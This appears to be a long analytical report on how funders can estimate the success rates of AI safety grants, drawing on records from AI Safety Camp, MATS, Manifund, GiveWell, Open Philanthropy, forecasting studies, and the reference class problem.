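Many AI safety grants pay for people to enter the field rather than for specific research. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work with a mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, in which Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of 101 participants from three camps. Because they looked people up rather than waiting for replies, their figures include participants who left the field.

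They found that 67 of the 101 (66%) had written something about AI or AI safety. Only 21 had first published in the area after the camp, not counting work that came out of the camp itself. Excluding people with earlier experience in AI or related fields left eight (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. A funder of the camp needs this last figure, because it estimates what the camp added rather than how many people were active in the field.

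A survey of the camp's former participants gave a much wider range. Of the 24 who replied, four (17%) said that the camp had been pivotal in starting their alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. But the camps had 249 participants in all, and if the camp was pivotal for none of the others, the rate was 1.6%. Arb Research settled on 5–10%. At a cost of $60,000 to $300,000 for about 100 participants, that comes to between $6,000 and $60,000 per new researcher. At 1.6%, it would be between about $38,000 and $188,000. Arb Research did not assess the quality of the researchers' work, and it assumed that more research is useful.

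MATS, a more selective fellowship, reports far higher numbers. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or internship or independently. If none of the other alumni were, the true share would be about 36%. In its call for applications to a later program, MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the area that are still active.

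The 78% for MATS includes people who would have worked on AI safety anyway, while the 8% for AI Safety Camp is meant to exclude them, so the figures don't show that MATS is ten times as effective. The two programs also start with different people. About 2,200 people applied to MATS's summer 2026 program and about 120 received offers, so many of those it accepts would probably have done well elsewhere.

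A newer analysis by MATS gives outcomes for 106 alumni who answered a survey in 2025. With the groups combined, about 64% had published something since the program and 33% had a paper at a leading conference. The figures were 36% and 18% for the two most recent groups, compared with 77% and 40% for everyone else. The recent alumni had had less time to publish, so a funder who checks results after a few months will get a rate that is too low. The employment figures are harder to interpret because the analysis lists at least 90% of respondents at AI safety organisations for most groups, but its written summary gives 50–80% or more. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound.

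| Group | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 101 participants traced | Any writing on AI or AI safety | 66% |
| The same | First publication in the area, after the camp | 21% |
| The same | Career plausibly changed by the camp | 8% |
| MATS, 72 survey replies (2024) | Working on alignment | 78% |
| The same, if no other alumni were | Working on alignment | 36% |
| MATS, 106 survey replies (2025) | Any publication since the program | 64% |
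| The same | Paper at a leading conference | 33% |

### Successes without a denominator

Manifund also runs a "regranting" program, which gives selected people a budget to spend on AI safety grants of their choice. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* presents the program's best results since 2023 and argues that a few successes can prove the program's value because giving is hits-based. It does not give the share of grants that succeeded.

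Its main example is Timaeus, a research organisation that received $143,000 from four of the regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole program had distributed.

A funder that knew the true value of its largest success might not need a success rate to judge the whole program. But the $7.6 million measures how much Coefficient Giving was willing to commit to Timaeus, so if Coefficient Giving is wrong about Timaeus, Manifund's calculation is wrong too. Neuronpedia, which received $2,500, is better evidence of uptake, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used its software for studying the inside of AI models.

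These two examples don't help a foundation estimate the odds that its next grant will succeed unless it also knows how many grants Manifund made to get them. Manifund publishes a list of all its regrants, so anyone willing to follow up each one could work out the success rate.

The same successes also appear in several records. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, is on Manifund's list of hits. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey wrote that Apollo would not exist without the fellowship, and former participants of AI Safety Camp listed it among later projects involving people from the camp. Manifund acknowledges that Apollo already had about $2 million from other funders before Manifund gave it $335,000. Both ACX Grants and the Long-Term Future Fund list Manifold Markets as a highlight. Adding up the successes that each funder reports would count these organisations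 two or three times and overestimate how often the field produces a success.

### Forecasts for 18 open proposals

The records of past grants mostly don't show whether outsiders used the work. FutureSearch tried to predict this in its August 2026 forecasts for 18 open AI safety proposals. For each proposal, it asked whether a named outsider would, by the end of 2028, take a publicly documented action that required substantial resources and relied on the project's new work.

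The forecast chance of success averages about 33% if the donor gives nothing and 47% if the donor gives everything the project still needs, so the predicted effect of the donation averages 14 percentage points. About two-thirds of the predicted successes would happen without the donation.

Individual projects vary widely around the averages. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants politicians to sign its public statements about AI risk. FutureSearch put the chance that it would have 250 signatures from members of the European Parliament and the parliaments of G7 countries other than the United States at 39% with no donation and 70% with $1 million. It put the chance that two official government proceedings would cite journalism supported by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism at 78% with no donation and 81% with the $171,000 Tarbell sought. A donor who picked the project most likely to succeed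 would choose Tarbell, although the donation to ControlAI would raise its chance of success by about ten times as many percentage points. Which grant is better also depends on the cost and on how much the donor values each outcome.

The probabilities also depend on where FutureSearch set the threshold. ControlAI had an estimated 120 to 130 qualifying signatures when the forecast began. A target of 150 would have produced a much higher probability, and a target of 500 a much lower one. FutureSearch also left out proposals that did not suit its question. The 47% average therefore partly reflects these choices, and a foundation should not use it as a base rate for AI safety grants in general.

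For three proposals, FutureSearch compared its system with Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic. The agent gave higher probabilities for all three. Assuming no donation, its estimates were an average of 12 percentage points higher, a difference nearly as large as the average effect of full funding. For ControlAI, the agent accepted the group's own count of its supporters and gave it a 55% chance. It also treated an evaluation of the campaign as independent, despite a notice at the top that some of the evaluators worked for ControlAI. But for GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to verify how developers train AI models, the agent found that the chief executive sits on a panel that advises the EU on its AI law, favorable evidence that FutureSearch's system had missed.

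FutureSearch sells these forecasts, and none of the 18 has been resolved. It says its system has outperformed other AI agents on thousands of other questions, but those may have been easier than predicting who will adopt a new piece of research. Forecasting all 54 combinations of project and donation cost $57, so a foundation could run a forecast as a check on its own estimate. For the hypothetical inspection tool, the closest comparison is the 31% forecast for Transluce with full funding, which is below the 40% the grant needs. But that forecast is for at least two documented users, and the foundation would be satisfied with one.

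### Can funders learn which grants work?

AI safety funders get much less feedback than funders that fight malaria. A malaria funder can check whether fewer people fall ill where it has spent its money, and over the years it can learn which of its staff choose grants well. If an AI safety funder aims to prevent a catastrophe, it may not find out whether a grant helped until it is too late to change course. Without results to compare, grantmakers may not get better at choosing as they gain experience, and they would not know whether they had.

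*Review of past grants*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, criticizes a $100,000 grant that the Long-Term Future Fund approved in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the author could find no sign of the game. The author said that many other grants had also produced little, and asked for a thorough evaluation of all of them. A commenter added that EA Funds had received roughly $50 million by 2022 without ever publishing an assessment of its grants' results. Another pointed to Sempere's review, but it was external and covered only about two dozen grants.

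The fund manager who had evaluated the game replied that the grant looked bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it again. He also argued that early-stage projects like this one produce little or nothing by default, and that nobody can analyse speculative work as rigorously as GiveWell analyses health charities. He may be right about the default for start-ups, but only three of the 17 grants with a known outcome in Sempere's review were outright failures. The grants in that review included research and conferences, which usually produce at least something.

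Lack of time is the other obstacle. According to the fund's managers, grantees send progress reports every six months, but the staff had not had time to do public reviews. Tying payments to agreed milestones could double the time needed to evaluate an application. Commenters suggested quicker methods, such as sending each grantee their original goals with a short form and checking a random sample of the answers. One commenter proposed spending 2% of the fund's money on an outside evaluator.

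An evaluator would still have to decide what counts as an effect. In the same discussion, commenters disagreed about the impact of *Universal Paperclips*, a free game about a runaway AI that more than 450,000 people played in its first 11 days. One knew of nobody who had taken up AI safety work because of the game and concluded that it had almost no traceable long-term impact. Another knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through it and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000. Asking people in the field the same survey question could help settle the disagreement.

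Funders could also test their own judgment with information they already have. The Long-Term Future Fund gave applications numerical ratings before deciding which to support. An evaluator who had not seen the ratings could grade a few hundred of the finished projects, and the fund could then check whether the ones it rated highly had done better. This would show whether the ratings predict which projects produce useful work, though not how much any project reduced the risk from AI. In a similar test, the US Department of Energy's rankings of small firms did not predict which firms would do better.

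## Do applicants and funders overestimate their chances?

Applicants usually overestimate their chances in the few fields where researchers have checked. In a 1985 survey, new business owners in the United States put their chance of success at 81% on average. Only 17% of American cancer trials published up to 2006 found an effect as large as their planners had predicted. Funders have a better record. Staff at two large funders wrote down probabilities for events connected with their grants, and the events happened about as often as they had predicted. The staff were somewhat overconfident about deadlines and about events they considered nearly certain. But most of the events were near-term steps such as hiring, and AI safety researchers often disagree about which proposals are good.

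### What new business owners expected

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. On average, they put their own business's chances of success at 8.1 out of 10, and a third of them chose 10. They put the chances of "any business like yours" at 5.9 on average.

The study compared the owners' answers with earlier research, in which at best half of new businesses lasted five years under the same owner. It did not follow the surveyed businesses themselves. The comparison is a little unfair, because the typical owner in the survey had already been in business for a year. Of the American businesses that opened in March 2013 and survived their first year, about 64% reached their fifth. Also, about 30% of the owners had bought an existing firm, which is probably safer than starting one.

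The survey also did not define "succeeding". About 87% of the 2013 businesses that lasted one year also lasted two, so an estimate of 81% may have been about right if the owner meant "still open next year". It was probably too optimistic if the owner meant "still open in four years" or "profitable enough to live on".

The gap between 8.1 and 5.9 is harder to justify. If the owners were typical of their kind, the two averages should have been about the same. Even so, honest answers can look like optimism. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies of the well-known finding that people think misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to the average person. Once the researchers had controlled for statistical artefacts, they found no optimism.

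In the business survey, 68% of owners thought their odds were better than those of similar firms, and they could all be right. If seven firms in ten have a 60% chance of success and the other three have a 20% chance, the average is 48% and most firms are above it. But a few very weak firms can't explain why the owners' average estimate was 22 percentage points higher for their own firms than for similar ones. Some owners may have widened the gap by counting firms that had already closed when they estimated the odds for "any business like yours".

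The most useful result for a funder is that the owners' confidence was almost unrelated to their preparation. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, experience, partners and starting capital. Together these explained about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave. Owners who had been open for 16 months or more were no more confident than those who had just started.

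If one applicant claims a 60% chance of success and another claims 90%, a funder therefore has little reason to think the second project is better. The funder would do better to ignore both numbers, start from the base rate, and look directly at each team's preparation. It would also do better to ignore the 70% estimate from the team with the inspection tool, unless the team can explain how it reached that number.

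### What cancer researchers expected

The planners of a clinical trial have to state how large an effect they expect, because the number of patients they need depends on it. *Optimism Bias Leads to Inconclusive Results* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2011) compared these predictions with the results of 359 large trials by research groups of the US National Cancer Institute, with 150,232 patients in total. Only 17% of the trials found effects that matched the planners' expectations.

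If planners' predictions were right on average, with some too high and some too low, about half of the trials would do at least as well as predicted, so the 17% should be compared with about 50%. The other 83% of trials did not necessarily fail. A treatment can help patients less than the planners hoped and still be worth using, and 70% of the comparisons in these trials gave a conclusive answer.

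A later review, *‘Optimism bias’ in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials*, covers 130 cancer trials published between 2007 and 2017. The new treatment was significantly better in 28 of them (21.5%). The review measures optimism by comparing predicted and observed hazard ratios. A hazard ratio compares how fast patients die or relapse under two treatments, and a ratio of 0.70 means that the new treatment cuts the rate by 30%. In trials with a significant benefit, the observed ratio was typically 1.07 times the predicted one, so a predicted cut of 30% would have turned out to be about 25%. In the other trials, the observed ratio was typically 1.32 times the predicted one, so the same prediction would have turned out to be a cut of only about 8%.

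The corresponding figures for the older trials were 1.34 and 1.86, so the typical error seems to have shrunk, although the two studies sorted the trials slightly differently. But the share of trials that reached the predicted effect also fell, from 17% to 9.8%.

These planners overestimated the size of the benefit, which a grant model should treat separately from the probability of success. If a foundation cuts an applicant's probability from 70% to 35% but keeps the applicant's estimate of what success would achieve, it has corrected only one of two inflated estimates.

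Of the newer trials, 64.6% gave no reason for the effect they had assumed. Some planners may have believed in their treatment, but they also had a practical reason to assume a large effect. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the assumed effect, so a trial designed to detect twice the effect needs about a quarter of the patients. A planner who can afford only 300 patients can work backwards to the effect that would make 300 enough.

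### Sincere optimism and salesmanship

The business owners were probably sincere. They gained nothing by exaggerating in a survey, and the typical owner had invested more than $20,000 and worked over 60 hours a week. Cooper and colleagues cite psychological research in which people exaggerated the merits of an option after choosing it. Applicants who have not yet left a job for their project may be more realistic, but the survey can't show this because it covered only people who had already committed.

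Grant applicants also have a financial incentive to give high estimates, and funders can strengthen it. *Transformative Research Is Not Easily Predicted*, an article in an ecology journal, discusses agencies that ask scientists to explain how their proposals could transform a field. The Good Science Project, a group that works on science funding, quotes the article's main findings in *Three thoughts on "high-risk" research*. Scientists who answered a survey strongly agreed that the emphasis on transformative research leads researchers to overstate the importance of their work. One compared the statements to an "essay contest". Applicants who honestly promise a useful contribution may therefore lose funding to those who promise to transform their field.

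This is evidence of what scientists believe about each other's proposals. It suggests that an AI safety funder that asks how a project will "prevent catastrophe" should expect grander answers than one that asks who will use the result. But it doesn't measure how much more applicants promise when a funder asks for transformative work, so a funder can't use it to decide how much to discount their claims.

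If applicants know that a funder wants strong preliminary results, they may also propose work that they have nearly finished. A stated 90% chance of success could then be accurate, but the grant would add little, because most of the uncertain work is already done. Good Science Project quotes the Nobel laureate Roger Kornberg, who told Congress in 2007 about his work on the structure of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. He said its prospects had been "virtually nil" at the start, and that the US National Institutes of Health supported it only once it was clearly going to succeed.

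Sincere optimists are already being honest, so a funder may get better estimates by asking them about other people's projects first. The business owners gave similar firms a much lower chance of success than their own, and Kahneman's textbook team learned how badly such projects usually went only after he asked Seymour Fox about earlier teams. To discourage salesmanship, a funder could ask for probabilities after it has made its decision, or promise not to reject anyone for giving a low one. It could also keep the forecasts and compare them with the results when the same people apply again.

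Some applicants may not be too optimistic. Most of the ACX grantees who rated their own progress said it had gone at least as well as expected, though their ratings may be biased in their own favor.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Funders have less reason than applicants to overstate a project's chances, but the person who recommends a grant usually wants it to go well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, can add forecasts to the internal report on each grant they recommend. One forecast was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Others concerned new hires, promises by companies to stop using caged hens, and whether the funder would want to renew the grant.

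Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed forecasts made by staff. By March 2022, they had made 2,850 forecasts and scored 743, of which 382 had come true and 361 had not. If the forecasters were well calibrated, about 70% of the events they called 70% likely should have happened, and likewise for other probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
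| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

A forecast of exactly 70% falls in the 60–70% row. If every forecast above 50% had been at the top of its row, 73% of them should have come true. 68% did, so staff overestimated these chances by at most about five percentage points on average. Applicants' errors in the other studies look much larger.

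The clearest exception is the last row, where staff were more than 90% sure and were right only five times out of eight. If each of those events had a 95% chance, five or fewer would have happened less than 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Still, eight forecasts is a small sample, and in a table with ten rows one is likely to look worse than the rest. A program officer who feels 95% sure should probably write down a lower number, but we can't tell from these data how much lower.

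### Calibration is not the same as telling projects apart

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a program officer gives each of ten projects a 70% chance and seven succeed. Each success adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each failure adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

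The officer in this example is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which three projects will fail. The ability to give higher probabilities to the events that do happen is called resolution. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

The last term depends only on how often the events happen. For Open Philanthropy it was 0.250, because about half of the events happened. Resolution was 0.037 and the overall score was 0.217, which leaves about 0.004 for miscalibration. Perfect forecasts would have had a resolution of 0.25, so staff achieved about 15% of the maximum.

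Even that 15% may overstate their ability to choose grants. The forecasts covered very different kinds of events, and some of the resolution may come from knowing that a charity will probably hire an analyst but a vaccine trial that deliberately infects volunteers probably won't happen. That knowledge doesn't help anyone decide which of two similar research teams to fund.

Prieto notes that staff typically spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast. More time might improve the funder's score, though Prieto was unsure it would be worth the effort. Untrained members of the public scored about the same as the funder, 0.21, in their first year of a forecasting tournament. The community on Metaculus, a forecasting website, averaged 0.150, but on different questions, and its users can update their forecasts as news comes in.

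The evidence for good calibration also has weaknesses. Forecasters normally scored their own predictions and could have given themselves the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Of the 1,345 forecasts ready for scoring, 45% had no true-or-false verdict, mostly because staff had not got round to scoring them. About half of all forecasts were for two years ahead or less, and only 13% were for four years or more. Longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as the rest, but staff chose what to predict and may have avoided distant events that seemed too hard.

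A funder with a similar record can therefore use its staff's probabilities for near-term milestones with little adjustment. If an experienced officer says there is a 70% chance that the team will release its inspection tool on time, moving that figure towards a base rate would probably make it less accurate. But most funders have no track record on other kinds of forecasts, such as whether a leading AI company will adopt the tool.

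### GiveWell's forecasts and what happened later

GiveWell, the charity evaluator, made 660 forecasts about its grants between 2021 and 2023. According to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), 198 of them had results by the time staff checked. Events that staff thought more than 50% likely happened slightly less often than predicted, and events they thought less than 50% likely happened slightly more often. For instance, forecasts in the 10–20% range averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened.

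These forecasters' high forecasts were a little too high, and their low ones a little too low. Lowering every forecast to correct for optimism would fix the high ones but make the low ones worse. Moving every forecast slightly towards the middle would be better.

GiveWell was more clearly optimistic about how long work would take. In January 2022, it made a grant for chlorine dispensers, which people use to treat drinking water where they collect it. Staff gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would estimate the program to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving cash. By then, they did not have enough new data to update the estimate. Delays like this also affect the calibration record, because late projects are less likely to be among the 30% of forecasts with results. A funder whose model requires success by a certain date should lower the probability more than one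 that can wait.

GiveWell has since gone back to some of its grants to compare the results with its original estimates. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) discusses four of these reviews:

| Program | Compared with the original estimate |
|---|---|
| Cash for parents who vaccinate their children in Nigeria | About twice as cost-effective |
| Chlorine dispensers | About a third as many users |
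| Mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | About the same |
| Advice to Tanzania's government on treating pneumonia | Hard to judge |

Staff expected the first grant, of $17 million, to prevent about 4,000 deaths, and now think it prevented about 8,000. The cost per child was half what they had predicted, partly because the program grew more efficient with size and partly because Nigeria's currency lost value. Alex Cohen, a program director, recalls that the grant was close to the funder's minimum return and says rejecting it would have been a mistake. A funder that automatically marked down every estimate for optimism might have rejected it.

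What went wrong with the dispensers matters for the other records too. GiveWell had assumed that about half of the people in the program would use them, but only about a sixth did. Nobody knew this for a while because Evidence Action, the charity that ran the program, was reporting much higher use. A separate study in Kenya then found far less chlorine in people's water. GiveWell thinks most of the discrepancy arose because field workers departed from the written procedure when choosing which households to visit or interpreting the water tests.

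GiveWell would probably have marked a forecast about usage as true if it had relied on the charity's own figures. Open Philanthropy's staff usually learned from the grantee whether their forecasts had come true, so errors of this kind could make their calibration look better than it was. AI safety funders depend on grantees' reports at least as much.

In Tanzania, the share of health facilities that stocked the right antibiotic for children with pneumonia rose from about 48% to 90%. A forecast of that rise would have looked excellent, but the government had already been working towards the same goal, so GiveWell cannot say confidently how much of the rise its $13 million caused.

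Two of the four GiveWell estimates were wrong by a factor of two or three, even though these were health programs with known costs and, in some cases, randomised trials behind them. An estimate for a speculative AI safety project could easily be further off, in either direction. Four reviews can't show whether GiveWell is too optimistic on average, especially as GiveWell chose which ones to present.

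### Can experts tell good proposals from bad ones?

Funders also adjust their estimates according to how good experts think a proposal is. How much they should adjust depends on whether those experts can tell which projects will succeed. Officials at the US Department of Energy could not tell this for the small firms they ranked.

It is hard to tell whether applicants and funders in AI safety overestimate their chances, because so few grants have a clear outcome. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied whether researchers agree with each other about research proposals. They had an AI model write 135 proposals on 45 questions and recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences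 with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when the researcher who expressed the preference felt strongly confident after the discussion, which was true of fewer than one in five comparisons.

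How often two reviewers agree puts a rough upper limit on their accuracy. Suppose each picks the better proposal 62% of the time and they err independently. They will both be right in 38% of cases and both be wrong in 14%, so they will agree about 53% of the time. If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they follow the same fashions, their accuracy must be lower than 62% to produce that much agreement. A single reviewer's mild preference should therefore move a funder's estimate only slightly from the base rate.

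Strong preferences between proposals deserve more weight than weak ones. For their test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time on these 92 pairs. By the same reasoning, each researcher could be right up to about 87% of the time on them. But nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers may agree and still be wrong about what would work.

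One AI model wrote all of the proposals, so they may have been more alike in quality than those a funder receives, and therefore harder to rank. They also didn't include applicants' names or track records. Sempere and Alexander both had the impression that experience was a good sign in the grants they reviewed, so real reviewers may do better when they can see who is applying.

Some discussions uncovered simple errors. For example, one researcher had misread a proposal. A funder can copy the useful parts of the method with little effort by having two reviewers score an application separately, discuss it, and then state how confident they are. If they still disagree, or agree without much confidence, the funder should keep its estimate close to the base rate.

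AI models did worse than people on the same 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most of the others were close to the 50% expected by chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Some models changed their estimated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they had been shown, despite instructions not to focus on this. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but none of these results would justify moving far from a base rate on a model's advice.

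## Which past projects should an AI safety grant be compared with?

If a reviewer's opinion should move an estimate only slightly from the base rate, the estimate depends mostly on the funder's choice of base rate. No existing record closely matches an AI safety grant. The best records of adoption come from other fields, and the records of AI safety grants rarely show whether anyone adopted the work. A funder can still use five tests to rule out many bad comparisons. AI is also making some older rates out of date, mainly for results that a computer can check.

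### One grant, many classes

The team with the inspection tool is doing a research project, starting an organisation and developing a software product, all at once. Each description suggests a different reference class:

- research projects: 53% of scientists with small exploratory grants from the US National Science Foundation reported a new technique, tool or instrument
- new organisations: 49% of new American businesses are still open after five years
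- new products: 18–25% of commercial products at a comparable stage succeed

The foundation needs a 40% chance of adoption to justify the grant. It would therefore fund the team if it compared the project with research projects or new organisations, but not if it compared it with product development.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects all the main accounts of probability, not only the view that a probability is a frequency in some group. A foundation can't avoid the problem by calling its estimate a personal degree of belief, because it would still have to explain why that belief should follow one record rather than another. Hájek's answer is that every probability depends on a condition. On this view, the tool has one chance of success given that it is a research project and another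 given that it is a product. That may settle what the probabilities mean, but the foundation still has to choose which one to use.

A foundation could compare a project with the class of past projects that shares the most features with it, but narrower classes contain fewer cases. Suppose the true adoption rate for tools that inspect AI models is 30%. A foundation that finds ten such tools will typically miss that rate by about 14 percentage points through chance alone (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10)). With 1,000 software tools of all kinds, the chance error falls to about 1.4 points, but the rate for software in general may differ from the rate for inspection tools. If it is 10 points higher, the total error is still only about 10 points, so the broad class gives the better estimate. The narrow class is better once the difference exceeds about 14 points, but the foundation can't measure that difference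 without more inspection tools to count.

Statisticians have formulas for this trade-off, such as Akaike's information criterion, which favors classes that predict outcomes well but adds a penalty for each extra division. These formulas need data on the same outcome for many projects, which AI safety funders don't have. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. A foundation considering one tool has to rely on argument to choose a class, while a funder with several hundred finished grants could check whether its probabilities were accurate for software, policy work and first-time applicants separately.

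### The dispute over the "outside view"

The outside view is easy to abuse because the person using it chooses the reference class. A program officer can compare the inspection tool with DARPA programs if they like it, or with commercial products if they dislike it, and claim to have taken the outside view either way.

Critics complain that people who debate the future of AI now use the term "outside view" for almost anything. It can mean extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. None of these requires counting past cases, but the label gives them some of the credibility that reference class forecasting earned in studies. Some critics would drop the term and ask people to name the method they are using.

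They also want a stricter standard for reference classes. If a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other, the comparison is only an analogy. A new British road easily meets this standard, because it resembles the 172 projects in Flyvbjerg's reference class about as much as they resemble each other. The 18 DARPA programs from 1991 ranged from fuel cells to vacuum electronics, but the armed services were a likely user of all of them. They aren't a likely user of the inspection tool, so DARPA's record is only an analogy for it.

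Defenders of the term reply that people usually make clear which comparison they mean. They also worry that people who give up the outside view will fall back on something worse, such as a detailed story about why a project will work. One of their suggestions is to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there are always several. For a grant, the wording matters less than whether the funder can name the reference class and show how many projects in it succeeded.

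A funder can limit cherry-picking by writing down several classes before looking up their success rates, and then reporting all of them. Suppose a foundation needs a project to have at least a 40% chance of success, and the applicant estimates 70%. If the foundation picks four classes and finds rates of 19%, 22%, 33% and 35%, it should decline unless it has strong evidence about this particular team, because all four rates are below 40%. If the rates were 20% and 60%, the classes alone wouldn't be enough to decide, and the applicant's estimate would still need some explanation.

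This works less well for an experienced officer, who already knows roughly what each record shows. Fixing the classes once for each type of application would be safer. Coefficient Giving's standard base rates for some of its programs have this advantage, because staff don't choose a new class whenever they like a grant.

### Five tests for a class

A base rate should measure **the same level of success** as the model that uses it. The foundation needs a rate for adoption, but the 53% for exploratory grants is a rate for results, and the 49% for businesses is a rate for survival. Neither figure belongs in its model, even if research projects or businesses are otherwise a good comparison. Much of the apparent conflict between the three classes comes from this difference in what the rates measure.

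**The past projects should have passed the same point of selection as the grant.** The foundation wants to know what happens after it pays, so it needs a success rate for funded projects. For example, of the early innovations backed by Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), the former US fund for poverty projects, 22% reached a million people. A funder that is much less selective than DIV should expect a lower rate.

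**The past projects should be similar in size and duration.** DARPA's budget is about $30 million a year per program manager, a hundred times the cost of the inspection tool. More money buys more attempts at the same problem and more time to find a user.

**A complete denominator.** The record should include every project that began, including those that stopped early or disappeared.

Past projects are a better comparison if the conditions they ran under still hold, but even one agency's record can combine several different periods. According to Cheney and Van Atta, DARPA worked mainly on space, missiles and detecting nuclear tests at first, then on the needs of the Vietnam War, and later on stealth and precision weapons. From 2001 to 2008, its director, Anthony Tether, had an unusually strong influence on which programs it started. Some of its offices deal mostly with researchers, and others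 with the armed services. Cheney and Van Atta concluded that atypical programs are common at DARPA, so an average over its whole history may not describe any period well.

The table applies these tests to the inspection tool. The grades are judgments, and another funder might change some of them.

| Record | Level of success | Point of selection | Size and duration | Denominator | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
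| European Research Council grants | Fair: uptake by scientists | Good: funded projects | Poor: typically five years | Fair: random sample, but only of completed projects | Fair: grants from 2007–2013 |
| DARPA programs from 1991 | Good: adoption by the military | Good: programs started | Poor: much larger budgets | Fair: 18 programs, listed ten years later | Poor: an unusual period |
| Startups with venture capital | Poor: sale or listing | Poor: investors have already chosen them | Poor: often many years | Fair: half are still running | Fair: founded 1987–2021 |
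| DIV's early awards | Fair: a million users | Good: funded projects | Good: about $400,000 each | Good: all 41 | Fair: products for poor countries |
| Charities from an incubator | Poor: cost-effectiveness | Fair: staff chose the ideas and trained the founders | Good: $50,000–$200,000 each | Fair: charities of mixed ages | Fair: mostly tested methods |
| Long-Term Future Fund grants, 2018–2019 | Poor: compared with expectations | Good: funded projects | Fair: about $35,000 each | Fair: six of 23 unknown | Poor: a much smaller field |

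No record passes every test. The AI safety grants are one of the weakest comparisons for the inspection tool, even though they share its subject. DIV's record, which includes projects unrelated to AI such as bus stickers and water dispensers, fits better than the AI safety grants do on four of the five tests and no worse on the fifth.

A funder can adjust a rate that measures the wrong level of success, as in the earlier example where 80% of teams finish their tools, but it can correct for a change in conditions only if it has newer cases to compare.

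### A technical project

DARPA and DIV are the two best comparisons for the inspection tool, but their success rates are 67% and 22%, one above and one below the 40% that the grant needs. The foundation should ask why the rates differ before averaging them.

One likely reason is that DARPA and its customers, the armed services, belong to the same department, whereas DIV's projects had to win over the public or find a government partner. The foundation should find out whether any AI company has asked for the tool. DARPA's record is the closer match if a company has assigned an engineer to test it, and DIV's is closer if the team only hopes that companies will be interested.

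The evidence of demand should require the user to spend money or time, as in the Defense Department's prototype programs. A letter from an AI company saying it would be "excited to see" the tool requires neither, so the foundation should not treat it as a commitment.

Some technical projects have no product. If a mathematician studies how an AI system could learn to hide its goals, the users of that work are other researchers, so research grants are the better comparison class. The European panels graded 20% of projects as breakthroughs, but a theory can be useful to a dozen specialists without being a breakthrough. The foundation should decide how many researchers would have to build on the work for it to count as a success, and then look for a record of past projects that uses a similar threshold.

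### A new organisation

Suppose two people ask a foundation for $300,000 to start an institute that will train inspectors of AI models. The foundation could use business survival rates to estimate how long the institute might stay open, but not whether anyone would hire its graduates.

The incubator's charities are a better comparison in size and purpose. But the two applicants have not had the incubator's research or training, and their method is untested. The incubator's estimate that 40% of its charities match the best in their fields is therefore a generous starting point.

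Records from AI safety can lack the data needed to calculate a survival rate. MATS, the fellowship for AI safety researchers, says that 10% of its earlier alumni have co-founded start-ups that are still active. That is a share of all earlier alumni, most of whom probably never tried to start anything. To calculate a survival rate, the foundation would need to know how many start-ups alumni had founded, including those that closed.

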